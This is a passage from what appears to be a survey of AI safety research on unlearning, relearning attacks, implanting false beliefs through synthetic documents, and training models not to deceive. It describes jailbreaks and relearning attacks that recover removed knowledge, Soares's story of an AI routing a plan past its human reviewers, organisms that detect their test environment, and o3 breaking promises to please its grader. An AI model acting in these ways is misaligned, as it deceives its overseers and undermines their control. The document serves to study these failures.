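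After a model was trained with RMU, Hu and colleagues easily restored its ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences on the subject.

### Whether the tests measure what was left

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that an attack can add information to a model as well as extract it. They tested this with TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. They took a model released before TOFU, so it couldn't have known the answers, and trained it on questions about some of the authors. Its accuracy on questions about the others rose significantly. The correct answers must have shared a pattern that the model could learn. If the model had been through unlearning, a researcher would have taken the same rise as proof of hidden knowledge.

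Feng and colleagues make a similar point about prompts. Łucki and colleagues had found a 100-token string that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55%. Such a string can hold about 1,500 bits of information, and Feng and colleagues estimate that the answers it elicited amount to about 1,430 bits, so in principle the string could have supplied the answers itself. This seems unlikely in practice, because Łucki and colleagues optimised the string on fewer than ten examples and tested it on more than a thousand questions. Feng and colleagues offer better evidence that a string can supply answers. They optimised one on a model that had memorised the test, and it raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, though it may simply have made a small model better at multiple choice.

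Feng and colleagues also object to the format of the answers. With an optimised string in the prompt, an unlearned model chose the right letter on multiple-choice questions 53.9% of the time but wrote the right answer only 26.3% of the time. Retraining likewise restored the choice of letters much better than it restored the probabilities of the answers' actual wording. They recommend limiting how much information a test adds and testing models in the ways people will use them.

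The result for historical dates holds up fairly well against these objections. Deeb and Roger ran the control that Feng and colleagues ask for, at least on the invented birthdays, and a model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining. Dates also offer few shortcuts that a model could learn from other questions, since one year looks much like another. The WMDP-Bio result is more doubtful because of the longest-answer shortcut. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) trained O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model on some of these questions, and the model then scored between 45% and 54% on others, depending on the set-up. Some of the apparent return of knowledge on this benchmark may be skill at taking the test.

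Łucki and colleagues' most striking result also holds up in part. According to Feng and colleagues, Łucki's group trained an RMU model on five examples from outside the forget set, and its accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from 29.9% to 62.4%. Five examples can't contain the answers to a thousand questions, but the model only had to choose among lettered answers, so the result doesn't show that it could have explained the material. Hu and colleagues tested written answers, so their results are better evidence of that ability, although related text may have taught the model something new as well as restoring what it had learned before.

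### Training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to remove. They trained a second model of the same design on the English alone. This second model represents perfect unlearning because it was never trained on Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the outputs matched almost exactly.

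Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had now forgotten Korean. But when Lee and colleagues trained it and the English-only model on Korean text, the bilingual model learned the language much faster. They also trained a third model, which started from random weights, to copy the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. All three models were trained on the same Korean text, so the text can't explain the difference.

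This suggests a way to make ordinary unlearning more thorough. The developer applies unlearning to a model, then trains a fresh one to imitate it, which is called distillation. The fresh model starts with no Korean in its weights and learns only from the original model's outputs, so it doesn't inherit knowledge that those outputs don't reveal. In some of Lee and colleagues' tests, the resulting models resisted relearning nearly as well as models trained on perfectly filtered data.

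The success of distillation depends on the teacher. When Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, RMU produced a worse teacher than maximising entropy did, and its student was less resistant to relearning. A student also learns every other fact still present in the teacher's outputs, including any from which the removed knowledge can be deduced.

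The main drawback is the cost, because the developer has to train a model from scratch. Lee and colleagues reduced it by damaging the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

*θ*_damaged = (1 − *α*) *θ*_unlearned + *α* *β* *N*

Here *N* is random noise, *β* sets its strength, and *α* (no longer the weight on the retain set) sets how much of the old model to destroy, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1. They then repaired the damaged model by training it to imitate the undamaged one. More damage made the knowledge harder to recover, but the repair took more computation. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60 to 80% of the computation needed to retrain. It required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labelling all of it. Developers who already distil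 large models into cheaper ones could add an unlearning step with little extra computation.

The gains were less clear on a more realistic task. With Gemma-2-2B and WMDP, the method made relearning harder but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. These experiments don't show how well a full-length repair would work on a large model.

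### The best results so far

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, report the best figures to date on Deeb and Roger's test. They began by asking why relearning is so easy. A model's activations vary mostly along a few dominant directions, which many texts share. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mainly changes the activations along these directions, and that retraining on a sample of the facts often undoes more than 90% of the change. Using a simplified model of training, they estimate the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction *k* as

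1 − exp(−*c* *σ*_k² *T*)

where *σ*_k² is how much the activations vary along that direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. Suppose ten steps reverse 90% of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same ten steps reverse only about 2%, and reaching 90% takes a thousand.

Their method removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so unlearning has to act on the minor ones. They combined it with two earlier techniques. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B. Guessing would score 25%.

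| | Hazardous biology | Cybersecurity | Historical dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | 57.6 | 68.4 |
| RMU, before retraining | 26.7 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| RMU, after retraining | 49.8 | 54.6 | 64.3 |
| Best combination, before retraining | 22.8 | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| Best combination, after retraining | 26.4 | 31.6 | 30.9 |

The best combination also did far less damage to the model than RMU. It kept the MMLU score at 63.8% or above, compared with 65.1% for the original model, while RMU cut it to between 45.5% and 56.8%. Much of the improvement comes from one of the earlier techniques, which filters dominant directions out of the weight updates. Without the new method, the two earlier techniques already held accuracy after retraining to 29.7% on biology, 37.2% on cybersecurity and 39.4% on dates.

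These are very good results, but they don't establish that the information is gone. Xiao and colleagues describe the minor directions as storing information specific to particular examples, so the method may be blocking facts one by one. Deeb and Roger warned that their test could miss this, so the low scores might reflect either deletion or hiding of individual facts. Xiao and colleagues also note that they focused on relearning and that other ways of recovering knowledge, such as clever prompting, need separate tests.

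Other recent work is less encouraging. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone the leading methods, including those designed to resist such attacks, within dozens of training steps. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that nearly all of the lost performance on WMDP-Bio returned after 200 steps, both for its own method and for the earlier ones it tested. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some models resist relearning only because unlearning has left them unusable. Among models that stayed usable, relearning raised accuracy by 27 percentage points for those treated with RMU and 30 for those treated with Adaptive RMU.

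Developers can remove knowledge more effectively if they plan for it before training. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that store chosen material in parts the developer can switch off, much as gradient routing does. With the Harry Potter part off, a model relearned the books about as slowly as one that had never been trained on them. This doesn't help with models already trained in the usual way.

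Rosati and colleagues question whether slow relearning is evidence of deletion. They rewrote models' weights in a way that kept the outputs exactly the same but changed how fast the models learned from further training. This made O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model learn hazardous biology about as fast as the unfiltered one, and made the unfiltered one slower than the filtered one. The runs lasted only 293 updates, so they don't overturn the evidence that filtering withstands longer attacks, but they weaken any argument based on speed alone, including part of Lee and colleagues'. Rosati and colleagues also built a simple model that contains no information about the target and still learns it in a single step. This problem affects Deeb and Roger's positive results less, because a change in learning speed couldn't supply the date of an event that isn't in the retraining data.

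Unlearned knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on harmless, unrelated tasks undid unlearning, and developers routinely update their models this way. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes an extra training stage that reduces how much knowledge returns after harmless or hostile training, although recovery still rises as the attacker uses more of the target data. A company that keeps its weights private has a simpler remedy. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests saving the change that unlearning made to the weights and adding it again after each round of training, which takes very little compute. Developers cannot do this for copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

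## Teaching a model something false

Filtering and unlearning both aim to leave a model without the target knowledge, but a capable model may infer what is missing. A developer can instead teach the model a falsehood in place of that knowledge, so that it already has an answer and no obvious reason to look for another. The result is an implanted belief, a false statement that training has led the model to treat as true. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin et al., 2025) counts a model as believing a statement if it behaves consistently with that statement in a wide range of contexts. This definition leaves open whether language models have beliefs in the sense that people do.

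### The case for deluding an AI

In *Deluding AIs*, Evans lists falsehoods that might make an AI safer. A developer could teach it the wrong way to make a weapon, or convince it that a very powerful AI watches everything it does. An AI that believed nobody read its chain of thought might reason more openly, which would make it easier to monitor. Wang and colleagues add that a lie about monitoring may work even if it only makes the model less sure of its situation.

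Evans also worries that deluding an AI may be unethical, and that it may have strange effects because it is hard to know what follows from a false belief. The AI might also realize the statement is false, either by noticing that it contradicts other things the AI has learned or by noticing that some of its training documents come from a dubious source. Evans thinks the outcome depends largely on how much written reasoning this takes. If it takes a lot, a monitor can look for signs of doubt and pause the model, but if it takes little or none, the delusion fails from the start.

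### What else has to change

If a fact changes, its consequences should change with it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, studied this in methods for correcting outdated facts. They write a fact as a subject *e*, a relation *r* and an object *o*, and an edit as

*δ*: (*e*, *r*, *o*) → (*e*, *r*, *o*\*)

The ripple effect *R*(*δ*) is the set of other facts that the model has to add, change or drop to match the edit. Moving Rome from Italy to France would have a large ripple effect, since it would also change the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in Rome. Giving the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe, has a smaller one:

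| Question after the edit | What should happen to the answer |
|---|---|
| Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | It should now include Prince |
| What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | It should now include Nicholas's profession |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | It should now include Nicholas, because Prince founded the label |
| Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | It should now include Nicholas, because this is Prince's full name |
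| Is Tyka Nelson a sibling of Prince? | It should still be yes |
| Who was Prince's mother? | It should stay the same |

Cohen and colleagues tested three methods that make small, targeted changes to a model's weights. They counted only edits that had worked and follow-up questions about facts the model already knew. Even so, average accuracy on the follow-up questions was 38 to 66%. Accuracy was lowest after edits to facts about popular subjects, which have more connections to other facts. With one method and model, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects.

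The models did better when the researchers left the weights alone and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this beat one of the editing methods by 29 percentage points. The model could evidently work out many consequences of the new fact, but editing its weights didn't make it do so.

Later work suggests why edits spread so unevenly. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes the side effects mainly to correlations between facts in the model's internal representations, which may not match the connections a person would draw. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a newer editing method, AlphaEdit, on falsehoods that take several paragraphs to describe. The edits often changed one aspect of the story without producing a coherent belief, and making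 many more of them didn't help. AlphaEdit works best on short statements, but one such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and adding the missing context blurs the representation it has to edit.

### Writing a world in which the falsehood is true

Synthetic document finetuning avoids this problem by putting the consequences into the training text. In Wang and colleagues' version, the developer proceeds as follows:

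1. Write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the false statement is true, and extract a list of key facts from it.
2. Have a language model think of kinds of documents that might mention each key fact, such as news articles or textbooks, and then of specific documents of each kind.
3. Have the model write the documents, criticise them and revise them to make them more realistic and consistent.
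4. Fine-tune the target model on about 40,000 of these documents, as if they were more pretraining text.
5. Test whether the target model now believes the statement.

Writing the documents for one falsehood costs about $80, according to Slocum and colleagues. They found that documents of many kinds produced beliefs that spread further than those produced by paraphrases of the universe context. They also mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a tag at the start of each synthetic document. Without these precautions, the model kept bringing up the false fact in unrelated conversations.

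Wang and colleagues tried the method on hazardous knowledge, including how to make ricin and methamphetamine. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku false instructions, then used a prompt with 400 examples to get past its refusals. The model almost always gave the false version. Its recipe for a petrol bomb called for orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint. Its score on a college chemistry test didn't fall, but the model complied slightly more often with harmful requests in general.

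A falsehood has one clear advantage over a gap in the model's knowledge, because an attacker who receives a confident answer may not realise that anything is missing. But Wang and colleagues did not establish that the true instructions had been removed from the weights. As a stricter test, they suggest fine-tuning the model to distinguish its true beliefs from its implanted ones and seeing whether it can learn to do so.

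### How deep the beliefs go

A model might repeat a falsehood when asked about it but ignore it otherwise. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested 24 implanted falsehoods in Llama 3.3 70B in several ways. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

Researchers tested whether an implanted belief generalised by giving the model tasks where the belief mattered only indirectly. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. The model usually acted on the implanted belief, except for the most blatant falsehoods.

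They then told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that stated the falsehood, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the belief over four turns of conversation. Most beliefs survived these challenges. One model believed that Kansas voters had narrowly passed an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, when 59% had rejected it. When challenged, it defended the false result with details from the invented history, such as high turnout in rural counties. Models that had only read the falsehood in their prompt often gave it up.

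Finally, the researchers looked inside the network. They trained a linear probe to distinguish true statements from false ones by the model's activations. The probe classified most implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. A stricter version looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements, including true statements that the researchers had implanted in the same way. For this they used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The results depended on how plausible the falsehood was:

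| Kind of falsehood | Example | Under challenge | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Held | Missed all of them |
| Earlier event | Kansas passed the amendment | Held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected them |
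| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed | Detected them |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers chose surprising real events to replace, so the untrained model already found many of the false versions more likely. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves what it was taught either. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference.

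Even a blatant falsehood can influence what a model does. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on a false inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when it could compare descriptions of that law and the inverse square law. They also trained a model on the false claim that human reviewers skip any code below a comment telling them to ignore it, then prompted the model to hide security flaws in code. It sometimes added such comments, which would help a developer find the flaws, even though it recognised the claim as false when asked about it. Putting the claim in the prompt, instead of training the model on it, also led the model to add these comments.

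### One lie against many truths

Soares, who used the round Earth to argue that a capable AI will work out what its developers withhold, also claims that a single lie puts whoever told it in conflict with the rest of the truth. The Moon's orbit, for example, conflicts with the false inverse cube law of gravity. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii from the centre of the Earth. Under the real inverse square law, the Earth's pull there is 9.8 / 60², or 0.0027 metres per second squared, which fits an orbit of 27 days. Under the false law, the pull would be 9.8 / 60³, and an orbit at the same distance would take √60 times as long, or about seven months. To protect the lie, the developer would also have to falsify the length of the month or the distance to the Moon, or invent a mechanism to explain the discrepancy, and each of these has consequences of its own.

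Slocum and colleagues' results support Soares. Many facts conflict with the inverse cube law, but few conflict with a different result in one state's referendum. On most measures, about 60% of the variation in success across the 24 falsehoods was explained by how likely the model considered the false answer before training. A falsehood therefore does conflict with other truths, but the number and strength of those conflicts vary enormously.

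Soares's argument also suggests that better reasoners should be harder to fool, but the evidence so far goes against this. Slocum and colleagues implanted six falsehoods in models with 1 to 72 billion weights, and the implanted beliefs were at least as strong in the larger models as in the smaller ones. This may be because larger models learn more from the same documents. Asking a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, to reason for longer also made almost no difference. It switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice for cakes, but its final answer was still 450°F.

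These results don't show that the false beliefs would last in a more capable system. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because beyond that the model only repeated itself. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives models little practice in questioning their own beliefs, and that future training might give them more. An agent with a search tool could also quickly look up the Kansas result. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent that regularly handles outside information may gradually correct its implanted beliefs, and they did not thoroughly test how such beliefs hold up over extended use.

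A lie is most likely to last if it is plausible and the model can't check it. This is true of lies about some details of oversight, such as how often a person reads a conversation. Falsely claiming that nobody monitors the model is riskier, since the model may see signs of monitoring as it works.

### Noticing that the documents are fake

The other way to detect a lie, in Evans's account, is to recognise its source. Slocum and colleagues made this very easy by putting a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also identified the false parts. When asked, the model could tell that such documents were untrustworthy, yet training on them still implanted every kind of falsehood except the blatant ones. Teaching the model about synthetic document finetuning beforehand made no difference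 either.

When the training text consisted of conversations in which the model was instructed to pretend that the falsehood was true, the model did not believe it once the instructions were removed. Slocum and colleagues think it had learned to play a role while keeping its ordinary beliefs separate. A future model might do the same on its own by treating suspicious training documents as fiction, and its developers could easily miss this. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that an implanted belief is no easier to check than any other belief, and that the model may only be pretending to hold it.

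### Results on stronger reasoning models

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used implanted beliefs to test whether reinforcement learning had taught a stronger reasoning model, OpenAI's o3, to follow its grader (the automatic process that scores its answers) instead of its developers. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on different sets of synthetic documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor.

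A version of o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues implanted the beliefs instead of stating them in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved the prompt or recognised a test. These versions of o3 had received no safety training, and the experiment measured how beliefs affect a model's behaviour, not how well they hold up under scrutiny. It still shows that implanted beliefs can have a large effect on an important choice in a model that reasons well.

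The experiment also supports Evans's worry about strange effects. In the earlier version of o3, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest, whatever the documents claimed about the grader.

Later training may weaken what synthetic documents teach. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, and another copy on documents about AIs behaving badly. After both went through reasoning training, they still differed on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents but scored about the same on realistic tests of agents. The documents were meant to shape general behaviour rather than belief in a particular fact, so the result may not carry over to implanted beliefs. A developer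 would still be wise to retest an implanted belief after any further training. Both o3 and o4-mini date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may be harder to deceive.

### The cost to honesty and trust

Wang and colleagues report that current models often express discomfort about being taught falsehoods. They leave open whether models have preferences that deserve moral weight. Either way, they worry that if models come to expect people to routinely alter models' beliefs, developers may no longer be able to convince them of something true. They therefore urge caution about using the method outside research. If a developer does use it on a widely deployed model, they recommend announcing this publicly and telling the model that it has some implanted beliefs, without saying which.

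Such a disclosure probably wouldn't undo the beliefs in current models, since warnings had little effect in Slocum and colleagues' tests, but it might help a model search for them. When the researchers asked models whether they held any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted one, apparently because the documents contained so many expressions of surprise. More careful writing could fix that weakness. A model that knows some of its beliefs are false also has a reason to doubt the true ones.

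Developers also use synthetic documents to teach models true things. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their Model Spec, a description of how the models should behave, and substantially reduced harmful behaviour in agents. A model that had learned to treat synthetic documents as likely lies might ignore these too.

Teaching a model falsehoods can also harm honest users. A toxicologist who asks about ricin may act on a confident false answer, whereas after a refusal they would know to look elsewhere. A developer can limit this harm by lying only about a few procedures that hardly anyone needs. Lies about oversight affect fewer users but put more trust at risk. If a model discovers that its developers lied about when they monitor it, it has good reason to doubt what they later say about monitoring, even when they are telling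 the truth.

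## Training a model not to use what it knows

A developer who can't keep a fact out of a model may settle for trained avoidance, where the model knows the fact but doesn't use it. The developer rewards the model for refusing, or penalises it whenever its output or reasoning moves towards the forbidden use, until avoiding that use becomes a habit. Ordinary refusals work like this. When someone asks a chatbot about nerve agents, the habit only has to hold for one answer, but it has to hold for much longer in an agent that works for days on a task where misleading its operators would help.

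In the notes on MIRI's site that use the round Earth as an example, Soares describes half of intelligence as finding truths in faint hints and the other half as finding advantages in them. An AI trained to avoid using a fact has to be very good at finding advantages and still overlook particular ones. Soares also complains that people who favour this approach tend to then propose jobs that depend on the forbidden fact. For example, they would train the AI never to exploit the Earth's roundness and then ask it to put satellites into orbit.

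### A delay at the laboratory

Soares's 2023 essay *Deep Deceptiveness* tells a story about how trained avoidance could fail without the AI rebelling. Soares calls the story fanciful and far too specific to come true as written.

An AI is designing experiments for a biology laboratory that people run. Its developers penalised deception in training, and the AI has developed an internal mechanism that detects the beginnings of deceptive thoughts and stops them. It prepares an unusually long list of instructions and checks the plan for weaknesses. In its records, longer lists have led to disproportionately longer waits. The AI extrapolates from these and estimates a more than 1% chance that the new list will tie up the laboratory for 200 years.

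The waits actually happen because the operators read long lists carefully to decide whether to discard them. Following older research on making AI systems easy to interrupt, the AI's developers kept cases of discarded lists out of its training, so it has no memory of them and doesn't know that a rejection is harmless.

The AI can investigate what causes delays, although it can't think about how to avoid review because that would trigger the mechanism. It finds that delays depend on how long a list is, how much it differs from earlier lists and, oddly, the kind of questions the operators have been asking that day. Its reasoning stalls when it reaches the operators.

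Another process inside the AI handles stalled work. It treats the stall as a fault and restarts the analysis, which stalls again. It then tries restating the problem in a general format and solving it there, which has worked on other hard problems. The format is a graph, a set of points joined by weighted links, with a goal to reach. Some of the points stand for operators, and the weights stand for how carefully each operator tends to check the AI's output. A brute-force search finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday, send a dozen or so small requests, and then send the long list.

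The AI has now planned how to slip its instructions past the reviewers. The mechanism never reacted, because it had learned to recognise deceptive thoughts about people and had never had to deal with graphs. Every step the AI took is one that its developers would want it to take on other problems:

| Step | Why it is useful elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Check a plan for flaws before acting | Catches ordinary mistakes |
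| Investigate unexplained delays | Finds faulty equipment and software |
| Restart reasoning that has stalled | Lets the AI recover from errors |
| Restate a problem in abstract form | Lets the AI reuse methods from strategy games and network routing |
| Search the abstract form for a solution | Solves problems that are too tangled to reason through directly |

Training the AI out of any of these would make it much less capable. The developers could instead try to make the mechanism react to graphs, but Soares thinks this might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

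Once the AI in the story has its solution, it translates the solution back into facts about the laboratory and finds that every step makes sense, so a lack of knowledge can't have caused the stall. It looks for another explanation, discovers that its thinking doesn't run normally on some subjects, and starts repairing this. An AI that doesn't know why it has an aversion could easily mistake it for a bug.

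Soares adds a more extreme version, in which the AI decides it isn't clever enough for a job and writes a second AI to do it. Nothing stops the first AI from leaving out the mechanism that blocks deceptive thoughts, because leaving it out isn't a deceptive thought.

### What the avoidance attaches to

The mechanism in the story responds to a representation, the form in which the AI describes a situation to itself. Whether a plan would get the instructions to the laboratory sooner depends on the laboratory and its operators. Let *r* be one description of a plan and *t*(*r*) a translation of it into another form. Let *D* be 1 if the mechanism reacts to a description and 0 if it doesn't, and let *V* be how much the plan would help with the task. In the story,

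*D*(*r*) = 1, *D*(*t*(*r*)) = 0, but *V*(*r*) = *V*(*t*(*r*))

Both descriptions lead to the same actions, so the plan is as useful after translation as before. This is what Soares means when he calls the advantage a fact about the world and not about the AI.

How much this matters depends on how well the mechanism copes with new descriptions. Suppose it has a 99% chance of recognising a deceptive plan in any one form. If the AI has ten independent ways to represent the plan, the mechanism has a 90% chance of recognising all of them. With 100 ways the chance is 37%, and with 500 it is below 1%. These figures overstate the risk of a miss because real representations overlap, so a mechanism that works on the first 50 will probably work on many of the next 50. But as an AI gets better at looking at problems from new angles, the mechanism has more representations to recognise.

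Soares concludes that success with a young AI is weak evidence, because a young AI has few ways to look at a problem. The notes compare this to Paul Tibbets, who piloted the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Tibbets's mother presumably taught him not to hurt people, and few people could bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one at a time. Whatever would have kept Tibbets from doing that did not stop him from flying the mission. The comparison is loose, since many people who think killing is wrong make an exception for war, so Tibbets may have had no scruple about the mission to overcome.

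An AI may not need to reason to get around a block. The essay *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes how, around 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms reproduced. Ofria's program paused after each mutation, measured the mutant's rate of reproduction in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and reproduce more slowly there. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they began to speed up at random, so some of them passed.

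Deception comes from planning in Soares's story, but natural selection has produced it in organisms that had no deceptive thoughts to detect. An AI agent that tries many approaches and keeps the ones that succeed could come to write misleading reports in the same way, whatever it was thinking at the time.

### Whether an aversion can hold

Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center read a draft of Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* and asked why the AI's nearest way around its blocks would be a graph search rather than something far more mundane. Soares thought it was a fair question and left it open.

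The problem is arguably worse in ordinary cases. Suppose a coding agent has learned not to think about evading review. It notices in a project's records that people accept short changes the same day but take a week over long ones, so it splits its work into short changes. Good programmers do this too, partly to help the reviewers. Nobody could tell from the agent's actions whether it was being considerate or evasive, and the agent may never have represented the difference.

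Xu also thought that most researchers who hope to train honest AI want to train it to report its internal workings faithfully, not just penalise deceptive behaviour. Soares had met researchers at major companies who seemed to think that penalties alone might work. Soares expected training an AI to report honestly to run into similar trouble, because the AI could understand its reasoning and still not care about reporting it.

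Several commenters on the essay thought that Soares had set the AI up to fail, because it wants to finish its experiments and applies all its intelligence to that, while its honesty consists only of blocks. One commenter imagined an AI that also wants to be honest. It would search its own plans for subtle ways they might mislead, and count a clearer explanation as an achievement. The commenter suggested that simple punishments might produce this desire, as they seem to in people. Someone who burns a hand on a hot stove comes to dislike the thought of touching it, and then the thought of wanting to touch it, because wanting to touch it leads to touching it.

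Another commenter answered that deception is much less like a hot stove than it seems. It takes many forms, so the AI would have to work out what all the punished thoughts had in common, and while doing so it might conclude that the punishments were just obstacles to its work. The first commenter saw no reason why the work should win. Honesty gets in the way of the experiments, but the experiments also get in the way of honesty, and an agent can value two things in a stable way. Suppose it devotes a share *A* of its effort to its work and the rest to honesty, and values the result at

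log *A* + log(1 − *A*)

The AI does best by splitting its effort equally between its two aims. The less effort it gives to either aim, the more it gains by giving that aim a little extra, so it has no reason to abandon one of them. Blocking certain thoughts doesn't create this incentive, because it leaves the AI's aims unchanged.

The formula proves that a stable balance is possible, but not that punishment would produce one. The first commenter didn't claim that it would, and pointed out a weakness in the idea. If thinking about deception is unpleasant, checking whether a plan is deceptive is unpleasant too, so the AI will tend not to check. People avoid thinking about how their plans might fail for much the same reason.

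Another commenter imagined people who keep certain rules for their own sake. Someone at their company suggests turning a dubious plan into a path through a network, letting a computer search for the best route, and hiring contractors to carry out the steps it finds. A colleague objects that this is only a way to get round the rules. The colleague is still averse to the plan in its new form because they ask what the company would actually be doing. Someone else replied that giving an AI a check this general, which keeps up with the AI's growing abilities, may be as hard as giving it the right goals. That seems plausible, because avoiding deception in this way is closer to an aim than a habit. To recognise deception under any description, an AI needs to understand it well and have a reason to keep looking for it.

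Human honesty is also an imperfect model. People often lie to spare someone's feelings or for small gains, and society copes partly because no single liar has the power to do unlimited damage.

### Where Karnofsky and Soares disagreed

*Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* applies a related argument to a hypothetical training method that Karnofsky chose because it is simple and fairly safe. Developers start with a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 that pretraining has somehow made capable of a top alignment researcher's work. They then use about ten rounds of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly as one particular researcher would. Karnofsky and Soares agreed that a perfect imitation of such a person should be safe.

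Soares was about 85% confident that this sort of training would still be dangerous. To imitate original research, the model has to learn habits such as removing obstacles, gaining resources and rethinking what it is trying to do. These habits help with almost any goal, so human writing is full of examples. If the model learns them slightly wrong, it will fail at tasks, and those failures will reveal the mistake. The model also has to learn to avoid actions that people would find obviously dangerous. Its training data has fewer useful examples of that, especially for strange situations, and nothing corrects the model if it learns the lesson slightly wrong. Soares therefore expected the research habits to carry over to new situations better than the avoidance of dangerous actions.

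The two traced their disagreement to two questions. The first was whether a realistic amount of training could make an AI reliably avoid obviously dangerous actions. Karnofsky thought it might. The second, which he suspected was more important, was whether useful research requires so much reflection and ambition. He could imagine an AI that does excellent alignment research while being dumb in many other ways and never seriously reconsidering its goals. Such an AI would stay closer to the situations in which it learned to avoid dangerous actions.

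Soares's confidence came mostly from playing both sides of an imaginary game. One player describes a way the AI could go wrong after training, and the other names something in the training data that would have prevented it. The first player then looks for a subtler failure. Soares expected the first player to win. Karnofsky thought someone who worked through the details might reasonably become about 70% confident in Soares's view, but he had the impression that several machine learning researchers understood the intuition and rejected it.

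They also discussed what should change their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should reconsider if AIs trained much like those of 2023 became the main contributors to alignment papers that seriously addressed the problem, while still seeming silly in important ways and without causing a catastrophe. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AIs were often lead authors on work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, but produced no alignment research of that kind. Soares was less hopeful that the evidence would be clear, because people disagree about which alignment research is good. Recent mathematical results by AI suggest that AIs leading work as interesting as an average *Science* or *Nature* paper, the first half of Karnofsky's condition for moving, is at least within reach.

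### Training o3 and o4-mini not to scheme

*Can you just train models not to scheme?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a direct test of trained avoidance, done in collaboration with OpenAI. Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals that the developers don't share. Models at the time rarely had goals that lasted from one task to the next, so the researchers measured something simpler, which they called covert actions. These include strategic lying and deliberately omitting important information, in tasks of perhaps five to ten steps.

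The researchers started with the released versions of o3 and o4-mini and trained them as follows:

1. They wrote a specification of up to a page, whose first principle forbids lying and deception.
2. They gave the model the specification along with a set of tasks, and kept the responses in which it acted honestly and gave the specification as its reason.
3. They fine-tuned the model on those responses with the specification taken out of the prompt, so that the model had to supply the principles itself.
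4. They ran reinforcement learning on similar tasks and scored only the model's actions. Scoring the written reasoning could have taught the model to write whatever pleased the grader.

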